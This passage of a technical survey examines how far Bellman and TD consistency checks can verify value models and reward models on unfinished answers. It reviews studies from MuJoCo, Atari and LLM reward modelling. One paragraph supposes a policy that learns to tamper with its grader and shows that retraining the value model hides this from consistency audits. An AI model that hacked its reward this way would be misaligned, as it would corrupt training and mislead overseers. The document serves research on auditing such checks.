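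An auditor needs final scores to tell these cases apart, and can then compare the first score with the final one directly. Adding up the TD errors along a run gives the same result. For a run that goes from A to B1 and ends with final score F, the errors are V(A) − V(B1) and V(B1) − F, which sum to V(A) − F because the intermediate score cancels. The individual errors also show where in the text the model went wrong.

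Without final scores, an auditor can still calculate a minimum size for the error. Since b(now) is the difference between e(now) and the average of e(next), at least one of those two must be half the size of b(now) or larger. A Bellman error of 0.2 at A means that the score at A is off by at least 0.1, or that the scores one step later are off by at least 0.1 on average.

### Slow drift and constant offsets

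Suppose a policy writes 500-token answers and has a 0.4 chance of success at the start. If a value model has a Bellman error of +0.001 at every token, the errors add up to 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, so its first score is 0.9 instead of 0.4.

This error is hard to find by sampling next tokens at one prefix. A correct score that starts at 0.4 and moves about equally at each of 500 tokens changes by roughly 0.02 per token. To measure an average change of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0005, an auditor would have to sample 1,600 next tokens from the same prefix. Comparing the first score with the average final result of 100 complete runs is far easier, because the standard error is about 0.05, a tenth of the error at the start.

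The auditor should also set the Bellman error tolerance for each token by dividing the allowed value error by the number of tokens in the answer. For a 500-token answer, a tolerance of 0.01 per token would permit a value error of 5, which is no restriction on a probability. To guarantee a value error below 0.05, the Bellman error at every token would have to stay below 0.0001.

A constant offset is even harder to find. Suppose a reward model's score for every unfinished answer is 3 points above the true expected final score. At each of the first 499 tokens of a 500-token answer, the current score and the expected next score are both 3 points too high, so the Bellman error is zero. At the last token, the model's prediction is compared with the actual final score, and the error is 3 points. Averaged over all 500 tokens, the Bellman error is 0.006. If the log leaves out the last step, the average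 is zero.

The offset is one example of a more general limitation. A model satisfies the consistency condition at every step before the last if, from every prefix, it correctly predicts the average of some quantity that depends on the finished text, such as its length or another grader's score. Passing those steps therefore shows that the scores coherently forecast some quantity, but only the last step checks them against the final score.

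Discounting weakens this dependence on the last step, because a discount factor γ multiplies the remainder after n steps by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, that multiplier is about 0.007 after 500 steps, so an auditor who checks a simulated robot for 500 steps has accounted for nearly all of the value error, unless the later errors are very large. For language models, γ is usually 1, so the remainder counts in full no matter how many steps come before it.

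### Equal Bellman errors, very different value errors

With discounting, the Bellman error at a single step becomes b(now) = e(now) − γE[e(next)], where e is the value error. Fujimoto and colleagues use this relation to show that the size of the Bellman error is a poor guide to the size of the value error, even when the auditor can check every situation.

Two value functions can have value errors of the same size but very different Bellman errors. Suppose γ is 0.99, and one function is 1 too high everywhere, while the other is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. In the first function, the errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation have the same sign and nearly cancel, leaving a Bellman error of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. In the second, the errors at the next states average zero, so they don't cancel the error at the current state, and the Bellman error has a size of 1.

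Two functions can also have equal Bellman errors but different value errors. If the first function is 100 too high everywhere, its Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1, which equals the second function's, but its value error is 100 and the second function's is 1. The function with the smaller Bellman error can even have the larger value error. If the second function's random errors are ±1.99 instead of ±1, the expected size of its Bellman error is 1.99. The first function then has about half the Bellman error of the second and about fifty times the value error.

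Fujimoto and colleagues also prove how far apart the two quantities can be. If the Bellman error has an average size of B over the situations that the policy visits, then

B / (1 + γ) ≤ average size of the value error ≤ B / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99 and B at 1, the value error is between about 0.5 and 100. A constant offset reaches the upper limit. The lower limit requires errors that alternate in sign, as in a system that moves back and forth between two states, one scored too high and the other too low by the same amount. Networks that the team trained on simulated control tasks came close to both limits.

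The upper limit of this range is 1.99/0.01 = 199 times the lower one. Without other evidence, a model's average Bellman error therefore has to be more than 199 times smaller than a rival's before the bounds guarantee that its value error is smaller too.

Without discounting, the upper limit B / (1 − γ) is infinite, but if no Bellman error exceeds B over at most n steps, no value error can exceed n × B. The largest value error must also be at least half the largest Bellman error. For 500-token answers, the largest value error is therefore between 0.5 and 500 times the largest Bellman error, and the steady drift described above reaches the top of that range.

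These ranges concern the size of the errors, after the auditor has squared them or dropped their signs. The exact formula adds the signed errors, so an auditor who samples complete runs from the policy and keeps the signs can compute the value error exactly, apart from sampling noise. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this, but they object to treating a small average magnitude as evidence of accuracy.

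### When the log is incomplete

The formula covers every step the policy might take until the end of the sequence, but a log often lacks some of those steps. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the log omits even one situation that the policy can reach from a logged one, infinitely many wrong value functions have a Bellman error of exactly zero on everything in the log.

Their example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and one action. The reward is always zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The log contains a single transition, from s₀ to s₁. Choose any number C and set

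V(s₀) = C and V(s₁) = C/γ.

The Bellman error at s₀ is C − γ × C/γ = 0, but the value error there is C, which could be arbitrarily large. Checking the transition out of s₁ would expose the mistake, but the log doesn't contain that transition.

The same two states can produce the opposite result. Suppose V(s₀) = 0, which is correct, and V(s₁) = −C/γ, which is wrong. The Bellman error at s₀ is then C, which can be arbitrarily large, even though the value error there is zero. The violation reflects a real error at s₁ but appears at s₀.

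Training makes the first of these outcomes more likely than it would be by chance. An algorithm that directly minimizes the Bellman error can adjust both V(s₀) and V(s₁), and nothing in the log fixes the value of V(s₁). It can bring the error to zero by making the two scores consistent with each other, without making either more accurate. A low Bellman error is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy in a model trained to minimize that error than in a model trained another way.

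Text logs have the same gap when answers hit a length limit. If an auditor has the scores of an unfinished proof at two points and nothing afterwards, and there is no discounting, the scores pass whenever they are equal, whatever their value.

The errors in the example can be arbitrarily large only because scores are unbounded. If scores and final scores both lie between 0 and 1, the remainder in the formula can't exceed 1. We can then apply the formula up to the first prefix outside the log. If every Bellman error before that point is zero, the value error at the start is at most the probability that a run leaves the log before it finishes. For example, if the length limit cuts off 2% of runs and the rest pass completely, the undetected error from the missing steps is at most 0.02.

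Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argue that the pessimism about Bellman errors has gone too far. Their guarantee concerns value functions for the best possible policy. Suppose every combination of state and action makes up at least a fraction ψ of the data. Let ε be the estimated root-mean-square Bellman error and δ a limit on how wrong that estimate is. The root-mean-square value error is then at most

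(ε + δ) / (√ψ × (1 − γ)).

They infer three likely reasons for the poor results of earlier work: inaccurate estimates of the Bellman error, data that covered too few situations, and candidates whose Bellman errors were all too large to be informative.

This is consistent with the upper bound from Fujimoto's group, which also guarantees accuracy when Bellman errors are small enough everywhere. The dispute is over whether the errors ever get that small. With 10,000 equally common combinations and γ at 0.99, the guarantee multiplies the Bellman error by 10,000, so an auditor would need to measure that error to within 0.0001 to be sure of a value error below 1. The coverage requirement can't be met for text. If ten next tokens are plausible at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible prefixes of 20 tokens, and no log contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Auditors of language models therefore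 have to sample complete runs at random from the policy, so that no type of continuation is systematically missing.

### Correct forecasts of a wrong reward

Suppose an audit has none of these gaps and finds a Bellman error of zero at every prefix, including the last step. Every score then equals the expected final score. Let R be the true reward. The distance between a prefix score and the expected true reward has two parts:

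V − E[R | prefix] = (V − E[F | prefix]) + (E[F | prefix] − E[R | prefix]).

The first part is the value error, which is the sum of the Bellman errors. The second is the average amount by which the final score overstates the true reward, R. Because R doesn't appear in any Bellman error, a consistency check gives no information about the second part, however many prefixes it covers.

If a reward model gives 2 extra points to any answer with a confident tone, a good value model learns to include them in its predictions. Its score rises as soon as the opening sounds confident, by the amount needed to predict the final score, so the consistency check finds no violation. Removing the 2 points from the value model alone would create one. The error is in the reward model, and finding it requires outside information about which answers are good.

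Nikulkov, whose prefix scores predict the reward model's own final score, covers this gap with what he calls a standard unbiasedness assumption, which sets the second part to zero. The assumption may be reasonable for answers like those in the training data, but it is much less safe once a policy has searched for high-scoring answers, because the search favors answers whose scores are too high.

Training harder for consistency can make the final score worse. Nikulkov trained reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a penalty on the squared gap between each prefix score and the final score. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the mean squared gap fell from 11.41 to 2.13, and the model picked the answer people preferred in 92.7% of pairs, compared with 92.6% without the penalty. With a weight of 1, the gap fell to 0.23, but accuracy fell to 72.8%. A small gap doesn't show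 that a reward model is accurate, since a model that gave every text the same score would have no gap.

### Giving every prefix the base rate

Constant scores are a problem for value models too. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers succeed and a value model scores every prefix at 0.6. Mean drift is zero between any two unfinished stages because the score doesn't change, and zero at the final step because the outcomes average 0.6. The model also passes the movement test, since the score moves only at the last step, where the squared change averages 0.24, exactly the starting uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4. Squared prediction error doesn't rise either, staying at 0.24 from the first token to the last prefix.

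A slightly less crude model, whose scores vary, also passes the regression test. Suppose it gives every geometry answer 0.7 and every algebra answer 0.5 from start to finish, which are the policy's true success rates on those topics. The average change is zero at both scores, so the regression slope is also zero.

These tests require consistency only on average across prefixes with the same score. The model that always outputs 0.6 is 0.3 too low at B1 and 0.3 too high at B2, and the two errors cancel.

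van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study this weaker form of consistency directly. They call a value function Bellman calibrated if, among all states with the same score, the score equals the average of the reward plus the discounted next score. A correct value function always meets this condition. The reverse does not hold, and they describe the condition as "a minimal reliability requirement, not a guarantee of value accuracy".

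Their main bound splits the value error accordingly. It is at most a constant times the sum of two terms:

- The calibration error is the typical size of the average Bellman error among states with the same score.
- The refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible relabeling of the scores, such as replacing every 0.8 with 0.7.

The model that always answers 0.6 has zero calibration error. Its refinement error over the prefixes B1 and B2 is 0.3, and relabeling can't reduce it because no single label is right for both. The constant in the bound contains 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee doesn't carry over to undiscounted text, but the distinction between calibration error and refinement error still applies.

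*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the corresponding identity for a single prediction of a yes-or-no outcome:

mean squared error = variance of the outcome − sharpness + lack of calibration.

Sharpness is the variance of the success rate across the model's different scores. The outcome has a variance of 0.24 over B1 and B2 combined. The constant model is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness, so its squared error is the full 0.24. A correct model has a sharpness of 0.3² = 0.09, which lowers its error to 0.15. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the limit in terms of what calibration is good for. A user can learn from calibrated predictions how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones. That may be enough to forecast a policy's overall success rate, but it doesn't help decide which of two half-finished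 answers to drop.

A test that uses only a summary of the scores, such as the regression slope of He and colleagues, can miss even more. Suppose a third of the answers start at 0.2 and rise by 0.1 on average, a third start at 0.5 and fall by 0.2, and a third start at 0.8 and rise by 0.1. The mean drift and the slope are both zero, although the model is inconsistent at every level. The weighted mean squared drift is 0.02 and would reveal the inconsistency, given enough answers.

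Checking individual prefixes exposes the constant model only at the last step, because its Bellman error is zero at every prefix whose next step leaves the answer unfinished. At the last step, an auditor who sampled repeatedly from B1 would find an error of −0.3, and from B2 an error of +0.3. With only one run per prefix, the auditor can group final results by something other than the score, such as whether the solution factors the equation. Reporting the squared error against the final score also helps, because if that error stays flat as the answers get longer, the model isn't using their content.

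### Violations caused by a change of policy

Some violations don't reflect any mistake in training the value model. Suppose a model is exactly right for an old policy, and an auditor samples next steps from a new one. The Bellman error is

b = Σ (P_old(token) − P_new(token)) × V(prefix + token),

summed over the possible next tokens. It is negative if the new policy has shifted towards tokens with better prospects and positive if it has shifted towards worse ones. When training teaches the policy in the algebra example to factor five times in six instead of half the time, the old score of 0.6 at A gets a Bellman error of −0.2, although the scores at A, B1 and B2 are all still right for the old policy.

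These errors, summed over the whole answer, equal the old policy's expected final score minus the new policy's. A value model that was exact before a round of successful training will therefore look too low afterwards, by the amount that the policy improved.

A weaker policy produces an error of the opposite sign, with scores that are too high. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide a process reward model's error into its error under the policy that generated its training labels and the difference in true success rates between that policy and the current one. They trained such a model on solutions to problems with images. On new problems from a familiar set, its errors centered on zero when measured against labels from the original policy. They then had a 2-billion-parameter model write 16 continuations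 from each prefix. Compared with that model's success rate, the scores were too high on average on both a familiar and an unfamiliar problem set. The bias was larger on the unfamiliar set, but there the problems had changed as well as the policy, so the familiar set gives cleaner evidence of the policy's effect.

A fixed reward model can't correct for this because it can't tell a question that is hard for a weak language model from one that is hard for a strong one (*V0*, 2026). Developers can keep updating the scoring model on answers from the recent policy, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) does, but updating isn't always necessary. Nikulkov used a frozen reward model as the value model throughout a training run and got a language model of comparable quality, so a violation of this kind may do little practical harm.

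An auditor can test this explanation by repeating the check with next steps from the old policy. If the violation disappears, the change of policy caused it. When the old policy is no longer available to run but its token probabilities are on record, the auditor can reweight the new steps by P_old/P_new. In the example, steps to B1 get a weight of 0.5/(5/6) = 0.6 and steps to B2 a weight of 0.5/(1/6) = 3. The weighted average of the next scores is

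5/6 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.6,

and the Bellman error is zero again. van der Laan and Kallus combine such weights with a fitted prediction of the next score, in a way that gives the right average if either the weights or the prediction is correct.

Reward hacking can produce a violation in the same way. Suppose the policy learns to tamper with the grader whenever it reaches B1, so that the final score there is always 1. The old value model still scores B1 at 0.9, so it has a Bellman error of −0.1 at that prefix. The error would be the same if the policy had learned to solve the problem honestly every time from B1. Once developers retrain the value model on the new results, it scores B1 at 1 and A at 0.65. Every Bellman error is then zero again, even though half of all runs still tamper with the grader.

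### What each result supports

Fluri and colleagues designed their checks to favor soundness over completeness, so every violation is a real fault but some faults go undetected. One-step checks on value models are sound only if the score is a forecast of the final score, the two are in the same units, and the next steps come from the policy that the forecast is about. The table assumes the first two conditions throughout, and treats a result as zero or nonzero only after allowing for sampling error.

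| Result | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero Bellman error at a prefix, with next steps from the intended policy | Some score is wrong. The current score, or the next scores on average, are off by at least half the Bellman error. | Which score is wrong |
| Nonzero Bellman error, with next steps from a different policy | The scores don't fit that policy. | Whether they are right for the intended policy |
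| Bellman error of zero at every step except an untested last one | The scores are a coherent forecast of something. | Whether they forecast the final score, and any constant offset |
| Bellman error of zero throughout an incomplete log, with scores between 0 and 1 | The value error at the start is at most the chance that a run leaves the log. | Scores outside the log |
| Pass on a test that groups prefixes only by the model's score | Early scores match later ones on average, to the extent that the test checks each score level. | Whether the model can tell good prefixes from bad ones |
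| Signed errors that average zero over complete runs from one prefix | The score at that prefix equals the expected final score. | Scores at other prefixes |
| Bellman error of zero at every prefix that the intended policy can reach, including the last step | Every score equals the expected final score. | Whether the final score matches the true reward |

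## Experiments in simulated control tasks where the true value is known

With a discount factor of 0.99, a value function's average value error can be anywhere from half to 100 times its average Bellman error. Only experiments can show where trained networks fall in that range. Simulated robots suit these experiments because a researcher can start the simulator in any state, run the policy from there and add up the rewards to get the true value.

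### The MuJoCo experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues used five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a policy moves a jointed body such as a two-legged walker or a four-legged "ant". They evaluated an expert policy, called the target policy, that had been trained for 3 million steps. Each value function had to predict the discounted reward that this expert would collect after a given action in a given situation.

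The data came from the expert and from noisier copies of it, with six noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At noise level 0.3, for example, the copy took a random action 30% of the time. Otherwise it took the expert's action plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. Each dataset had 1 million transitions, each recording a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. Data is on-policy if it comes from the target policy and off-policy otherwise.

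Both MuJoCo and the expert are deterministic, so there is only one possible next step. The TD error therefore equals the Bellman error, and a single run of 1,000 steps gives the true value almost exactly. The team reported the mean squared Bellman error and the average size of the value error, and divided the value error by the expert's average true value on that task. A value error of 0.50 is therefore half the average true value.

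### Three ways to train a value function

Let Q(s, a) be the network's score for action a in situation s. Let r be the reward, s′ the next situation and a′ the target policy's action there. The experiments compared three training methods:

- Bellman residual minimization reduces (Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, a′))² by adjusting both scores. It directly minimizes the error that a consistency check measures.
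- Fitted Q-evaluation uses the same squared difference but takes the next score from a slowly updated copy of the network. Training adjusts only Q(s, a), and the copy gradually follows.
- Monte Carlo training ignores the Bellman equation and fits Q(s, a) to the discounted rewards that actually followed.

Suppose two successive situations have scores of 10 and 6, with no reward in between and almost no discounting. Residual minimization can close the gap by lowering the 10 and raising the 6, which makes the second score less accurate if 6 was right. Fitted Q-evaluation only moves the 10 towards the 6.

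### Lower Bellman error, higher value error

On the expert's own data, residual minimization usually had the lowest Bellman error of the three methods and the highest value error, although its predictions were still fairly good. The difference grew when the data came from noisy copies of the expert. The table compares two of the methods.

| Task and noise level | Residual minimization: Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
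|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper, 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d, 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On HalfCheetah at noise level 0.5, fitted Q-evaluation had 1,600 times the Bellman error of residual minimization but half the value error. At that noise level, an auditor who chose the function with the lower Bellman error would have chosen the less accurate one on all five tasks.

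Missing data explains most of the error on HalfCheetah. A mean squared Bellman error of 0.09 corresponds to a typical error of 0.3 in units of reward. If the errors had been that small everywhere the expert would go, the value error could not have exceeded about 30. It was about 690, so nearly all of it must come from situations the data didn't cover. Residual minimization tended to give scores closer to the value of the noisy policy that collected the data than to the expert's. When the team repeated the training for a much weaker target policy, the scores on the noisiest datasets were the same, which shows that they were largely independent of the target policy.

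Fitted Q-evaluation also has to score situations missing from the data, but its training does not adjust those scores to agree with the rest. If the network generalizes well enough to score the missing situations more accurately than the ones in the data, the next round of training reduces the largest scoring error among the situations in the data.

To test the case with no missing data, Fujimoto's group trained networks on one complete run of the expert, with 1,000 transitions. On HalfCheetah, residual minimization had an average absolute Bellman error of 0.41 and an average absolute value error of 23.39, both in units of reward. The corresponding errors were 0.76 and 8.89 for fitted Q-evaluation, and 2.76 and 2.75 for Monte Carlo training. The network with the lowest Bellman error therefore had more than eight times the value error of the network with the highest. Its value errors at neighboring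 steps had the same sign and similar sizes, so they nearly canceled in the Bellman error. Hopper and Walker2d also showed a reversal. On Ant and Humanoid, however, Monte Carlo training had both the lowest Bellman error and the lowest value error, so the check would have picked the right network.

The methods ranked in the same order on the expert's data with 50,000 transitions instead of 1 million, and with ten times as much training. In the off-policy comparison, the scores from fitted Q-evaluation diverged in several HalfCheetah runs at noise levels 0.1 and 0.2. The averages exclude these runs, which favors fitted Q-evaluation. A consistency check would presumably have flagged them, since scores that grow without limit usually have very large Bellman errors.

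### Comparing functions trained by the same method

The same experiments also contain evidence for the check. For each task and method, the team took 60 networks, ten from each dataset, and measured both errors on the expert's own data. The correlation between the errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across the five tasks for networks trained by residual minimization. For fitted Q-evaluation, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four tasks but only 0.11 on Humanoid. The team suggests that networks trained in the same way have similar biases, so their errors cancel to a similar degree and the size of the Bellman error becomes informative.

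The fitted Q-evaluation figures leave out the 30% of networks with the highest Bellman errors, because outliers distort correlations. The correlations depended heavily on the test data. When the team measured the errors on data with a noise level of only 0.1, the correlation for residual minimization turned negative on every task, ranging from −0.46 to −0.83. For fitted Q-evaluation, it ranged from 0.85 on Hopper to −0.90 on Walker2d.

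Even the strong correlations may overstate how well the check works. The 60 networks learned from datasets of very different quality, which could raise or lower both errors together. In that case, a high correlation shows that the check can distinguish networks trained on good data from those trained on poor data, which is easier than ranking networks trained on the same data. The paper's only comparison of networks trained on the same data used ten networks per method, with a noise level of 0.1 in both training and testing. The results varied widely, and for fitted Q-evaluation the correlation was 0.92 on HalfCheetah and −0.14 on Walker2d.

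The check is most promising for comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training, because they share an architecture and training method. If an auditor tests them on fresh data from the policy that the scores describe, a falling Bellman error is reasonable evidence that the scores are improving. This is an extrapolation, however, because the experiments compared finished networks. Bellman error alone is not a sound way to rank models trained by different methods, especially if one of them was trained to minimize it.

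A rising error between checkpoints is harder to interpret. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) describes how TD error on held-out data can increase during training even when the network hasn't memorized its training data. Each update to the target copy can change the scores of unseen transitions, and a small network may be unable to match the new scores. Larger networks generally had lower TD errors, so a comparison across model sizes partly measures capacity.

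Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) give a more favorable account of TD error in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*. They studied agents that learn from a limited amount of their own experience and identified high TD error on held-out transitions as the main cause of poor performance. Using this error to choose among models during training worked well on two families of control tasks. This softens the 2022 conclusion for agents that collect their own data, because their test data comes from policies close to the current one. But the study measured how well the agents performed, not value error. Adding 100 to every correct value makes them all wrong but leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Low value error does limit the loss in performance, though the guarantee is loose. A theorem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that if no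 value is off by more than ε, an agent that always picks the highest-valued action loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, which is 198ε when γ is 0.99.

### Choosing a model from logged data

Offline model selection means choosing among trained models using only logged data. Zitovsky and colleagues developed Supervised Bellman Validation, a more accurate way to estimate the Bellman error for this purpose. For each candidate, they train a separate regression model that takes the current situation and action and predicts the reward plus the candidate's discounted next score. The regression averages out the randomness in individual next steps. They then compare the candidate's scores with these predictions on held-out data.

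Their largest test used logs from four Atari games. For three of the games, the candidates were 50 checkpoints from each of two training setups, or 100 networks in total. Each selection method picked five networks, and the table gives the average game score of those five on a scale where 0% is the worst possible selection and 100% the best.

| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
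|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation of each policy | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |
| Reweighting logged rewards | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |

The figures for fitted Q-evaluation come from one dataset per game, and the other figures come from three. In two smaller tests, squared TD error did well on a bicycle-balancing task with little randomness and badly in a noisy simulation of a mobile health program. The regression estimate did well in both.

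These results show that Bellman error can be useful for selection, but only if some candidates have low errors. In a toy problem with 30 candidates, the high-error function with the lowest Bellman error produced a policy with a return of 0.185, while another function in that group had a return of 0.953. Selection worked once the low-error functions were included. On Atari, when the only candidates were networks from the shallower of the two setups, all of which had large Bellman errors, the method also chose networks much worse than the best available. It took almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end graphics processors.

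The Atari candidates all came from versions of one algorithm, which, like fitted Q-evaluation, uses a slowly updated target. None had been trained to minimize the Bellman error directly, so the test left out the kind of model that caused the reversals in MuJoCo. The test also judged the choices by game scores rather than value error. The results therefore weaken the 2022 conclusion about choosing policies more than the one about measuring value error.

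### Keeping the signs of the errors

Work from 2025 and 2026 tests value estimates more directly. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 15 versions of the Hopper simulator with different gravity and 15 with different levels of random noise. They treated one version as the real world. For each version, they estimated a policy's values from 128 simulated runs per value, and these estimates served as the candidates. Each selection method used 3,200 transitions from the "real" version to try to identify the right candidate.

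LSTD-Tournament multiplies a candidate's TD errors by the scores of each candidate and averages the products. For a correct value function, every average is zero apart from sampling error. The method judges each candidate by its largest average, ignoring sign. Because it ignores the sign only after averaging, random variation in the next step cancels instead of accumulating. The method performed reliably across the simulators. Some other methods did better in certain cases but failed badly when a different version of the environment served as the real world. For example, a simple method that picks the simulator whose predicted next states are closest to the real ones did poorly when the real world was very noisy.

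van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, weight the TD errors by the difference between two candidates' scores. If the other candidate happens to be exactly right, that difference is the value error e. The average then becomes

E[e × b] = E[e²] − γE[e × e(next)] ≥ (1 − γ)E[e²],

where b is the Bellman error. The inequality holds for on-policy data in which current and next situations are equally distributed. Under those conditions, a function with any value error can't pass. The weighting also reduces the advantage of a biased function. With γ at 0.99, a constant offset of 1 has a squared Bellman error 10,000 times smaller than that of random errors of ±1, but its weighted average is only 100 times smaller. Nobody knows which candidate is closest to the truth, so the method tries them all and takes the worst result,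 with a penalty that limits the influence of poor comparisons.

In 60 settings from the Hopper benchmark, the value function chosen by the new method misjudged the policy's return by 1.78 on average. The errors were 2.46 and 3.09 for the two versions of LSTD-Tournament and 6.75 for squared TD error. When the data poorly covered the situations the policy encounters, the errors rose to 5.26 for the new method and 12.02 for squared TD error.

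A second benchmark used 220 combinations of policy and dataset from four MuJoCo environments, with 60 candidates for each, all trained by fitted Q-evaluation. The average error, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies, was 0.60 for the new method, 0.59 for the better version of LSTD-Tournament and 0.73 for squared TD error. MuJoCo is deterministic and the tests average over the policy's next actions, so random variation should explain little of this difference. The size of the Bellman error was a poorer guide than signed averages even though one method had trained every candidate, which supports the 2022 conclusion for off-policy data. The signed tests were still far from accurate, with errors of more than half the range, although some of that may be due to the candidates themselves.

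### Disagreement between a learned model and learned values

Some agents also learn a model of their environment, which predicts the next state and reward. Such an agent can estimate a state's value directly with its value function, or it can use the model to predict k steps ahead, add up the discounted rewards, and add the discounted value estimate of the last predicted state. If both the model and the values are right, every choice of k gives the same answer. The gap between the direct estimate and the k-step one is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the predicted path.

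In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021) use the standard deviation of these estimates to measure how uncertain an agent should be. They trained agents on different numbers of levels from five video games, then tested them on new levels. The estimates agreed closely on familiar levels and less closely on new ones. Training on more levels reduced the disagreement on new levels, and test scores improved as the disagreement fell.

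The signal also helped with exploration. In a walking task with all rewards below 0.3 removed, the original agent scored 570 out of 1,000. Planning with the average of the estimates raised this to 690, and adding a bonus for disagreement raised it to 1,000, although each figure comes from only three runs.

Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar situations without new data from the environment, but it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the value function share. This is a particular risk for the agent in the walking task because it learns its values entirely from the model's imagined runs. Filos and colleagues did not compare disagreement with true value errors, so their results support using it as a warning that a score may be unreliable, but not as a measure of how wrong the score is.

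## Audits of preference reward models on unfinished answers

Developers train preference reward models only on finished answers. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model can minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on these answers and still assign an arbitrary score to every unfinished answer. In their example, the model outputs 0 at every token before the last and the right score at the last one. A search procedure that chose tokens by these scores would get no guidance until the last token.

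Real networks may do better than this, because the weights that score the last token also process the earlier ones. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested existing reward models on pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. They cut both replies in each pair to the same length and compared the scores. The opening of the preferred reply scored higher in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. They counted ties as failures, so pairs with identical openings lower these figures slightly.

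### Training early scores to predict the final one

The most detailed audit is by Nikulkov, who trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset, keeping a tenth of them for testing. He started from seven open language models: six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each, he compared an ordinary reward model with one trained by his method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM).

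TCRM keeps the usual preference loss and adds two terms. Here, r(k) is the score after k tokens and r(K) is the score of the complete answer.

- The lookahead loss adds up (r(k) − r(K))² over all the earlier tokens. It corresponds to Monte Carlo training of a value model, with the reward model's own final score in place of an observed reward.
- The smoothness loss adds up (r(k−1) − r(k))² over successive tokens. It corresponds to temporal-difference learning, in which each score moves towards the next one.

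In both losses, training adjusts the earlier score and treats the later one as a fixed target. If training with the smoothness loss adjusted both, the value that minimizes the loss for each score would be midway between the previous score and the expected next score. With a previous score of 0 and an expected next score of 1, that value is 0.5, but a consistent model would output 1.

The table shows results on test pairs. Halfway accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher when the model has read only the first half of each answer. The gap is the mean squared difference between prefix scores and the final score.

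| Starting model | Halfway accuracy: ordinary | Halfway accuracy: TCRM | Final accuracy: ordinary | Final accuracy: TCRM | Gap: ordinary | Gap: TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% | 10.70 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 6.22 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 20.58 | 1.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 10.68 | 2.22 |
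| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 5.16 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 13.62 | 1.22 |

Most of the ordinary models performed close to chance halfway through an answer. TCRM improved every model at that point and changed final accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 50% to 88.9%, but those numbers come from different models. Qwen3 32B rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, a gain of 28.8 points. The largest gain was 33.6 points, for Llama.

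Some of the halfway accuracy may come from length. A longer answer has a longer first half, so if people in this dataset tended to prefer the longer answer in each pair, a model could do well by scoring longer prefixes higher. Cutting both answers at the same number of tokens, as Xie and colleagues did, would remove that cue.

### What a small gap measures

The gap is harder to interpret than the accuracy because it depends on the scale of the scores. Halving all of a model's scores would cut its gap to a quarter without changing its rankings. The preference loss discourages this shrinkage because it treats differences between scores as log-odds, but shrinkage lowers both of the added losses. Nikulkov compares raw gaps, but dividing each gap by the variance of the final scores would remove the dependence on scale.

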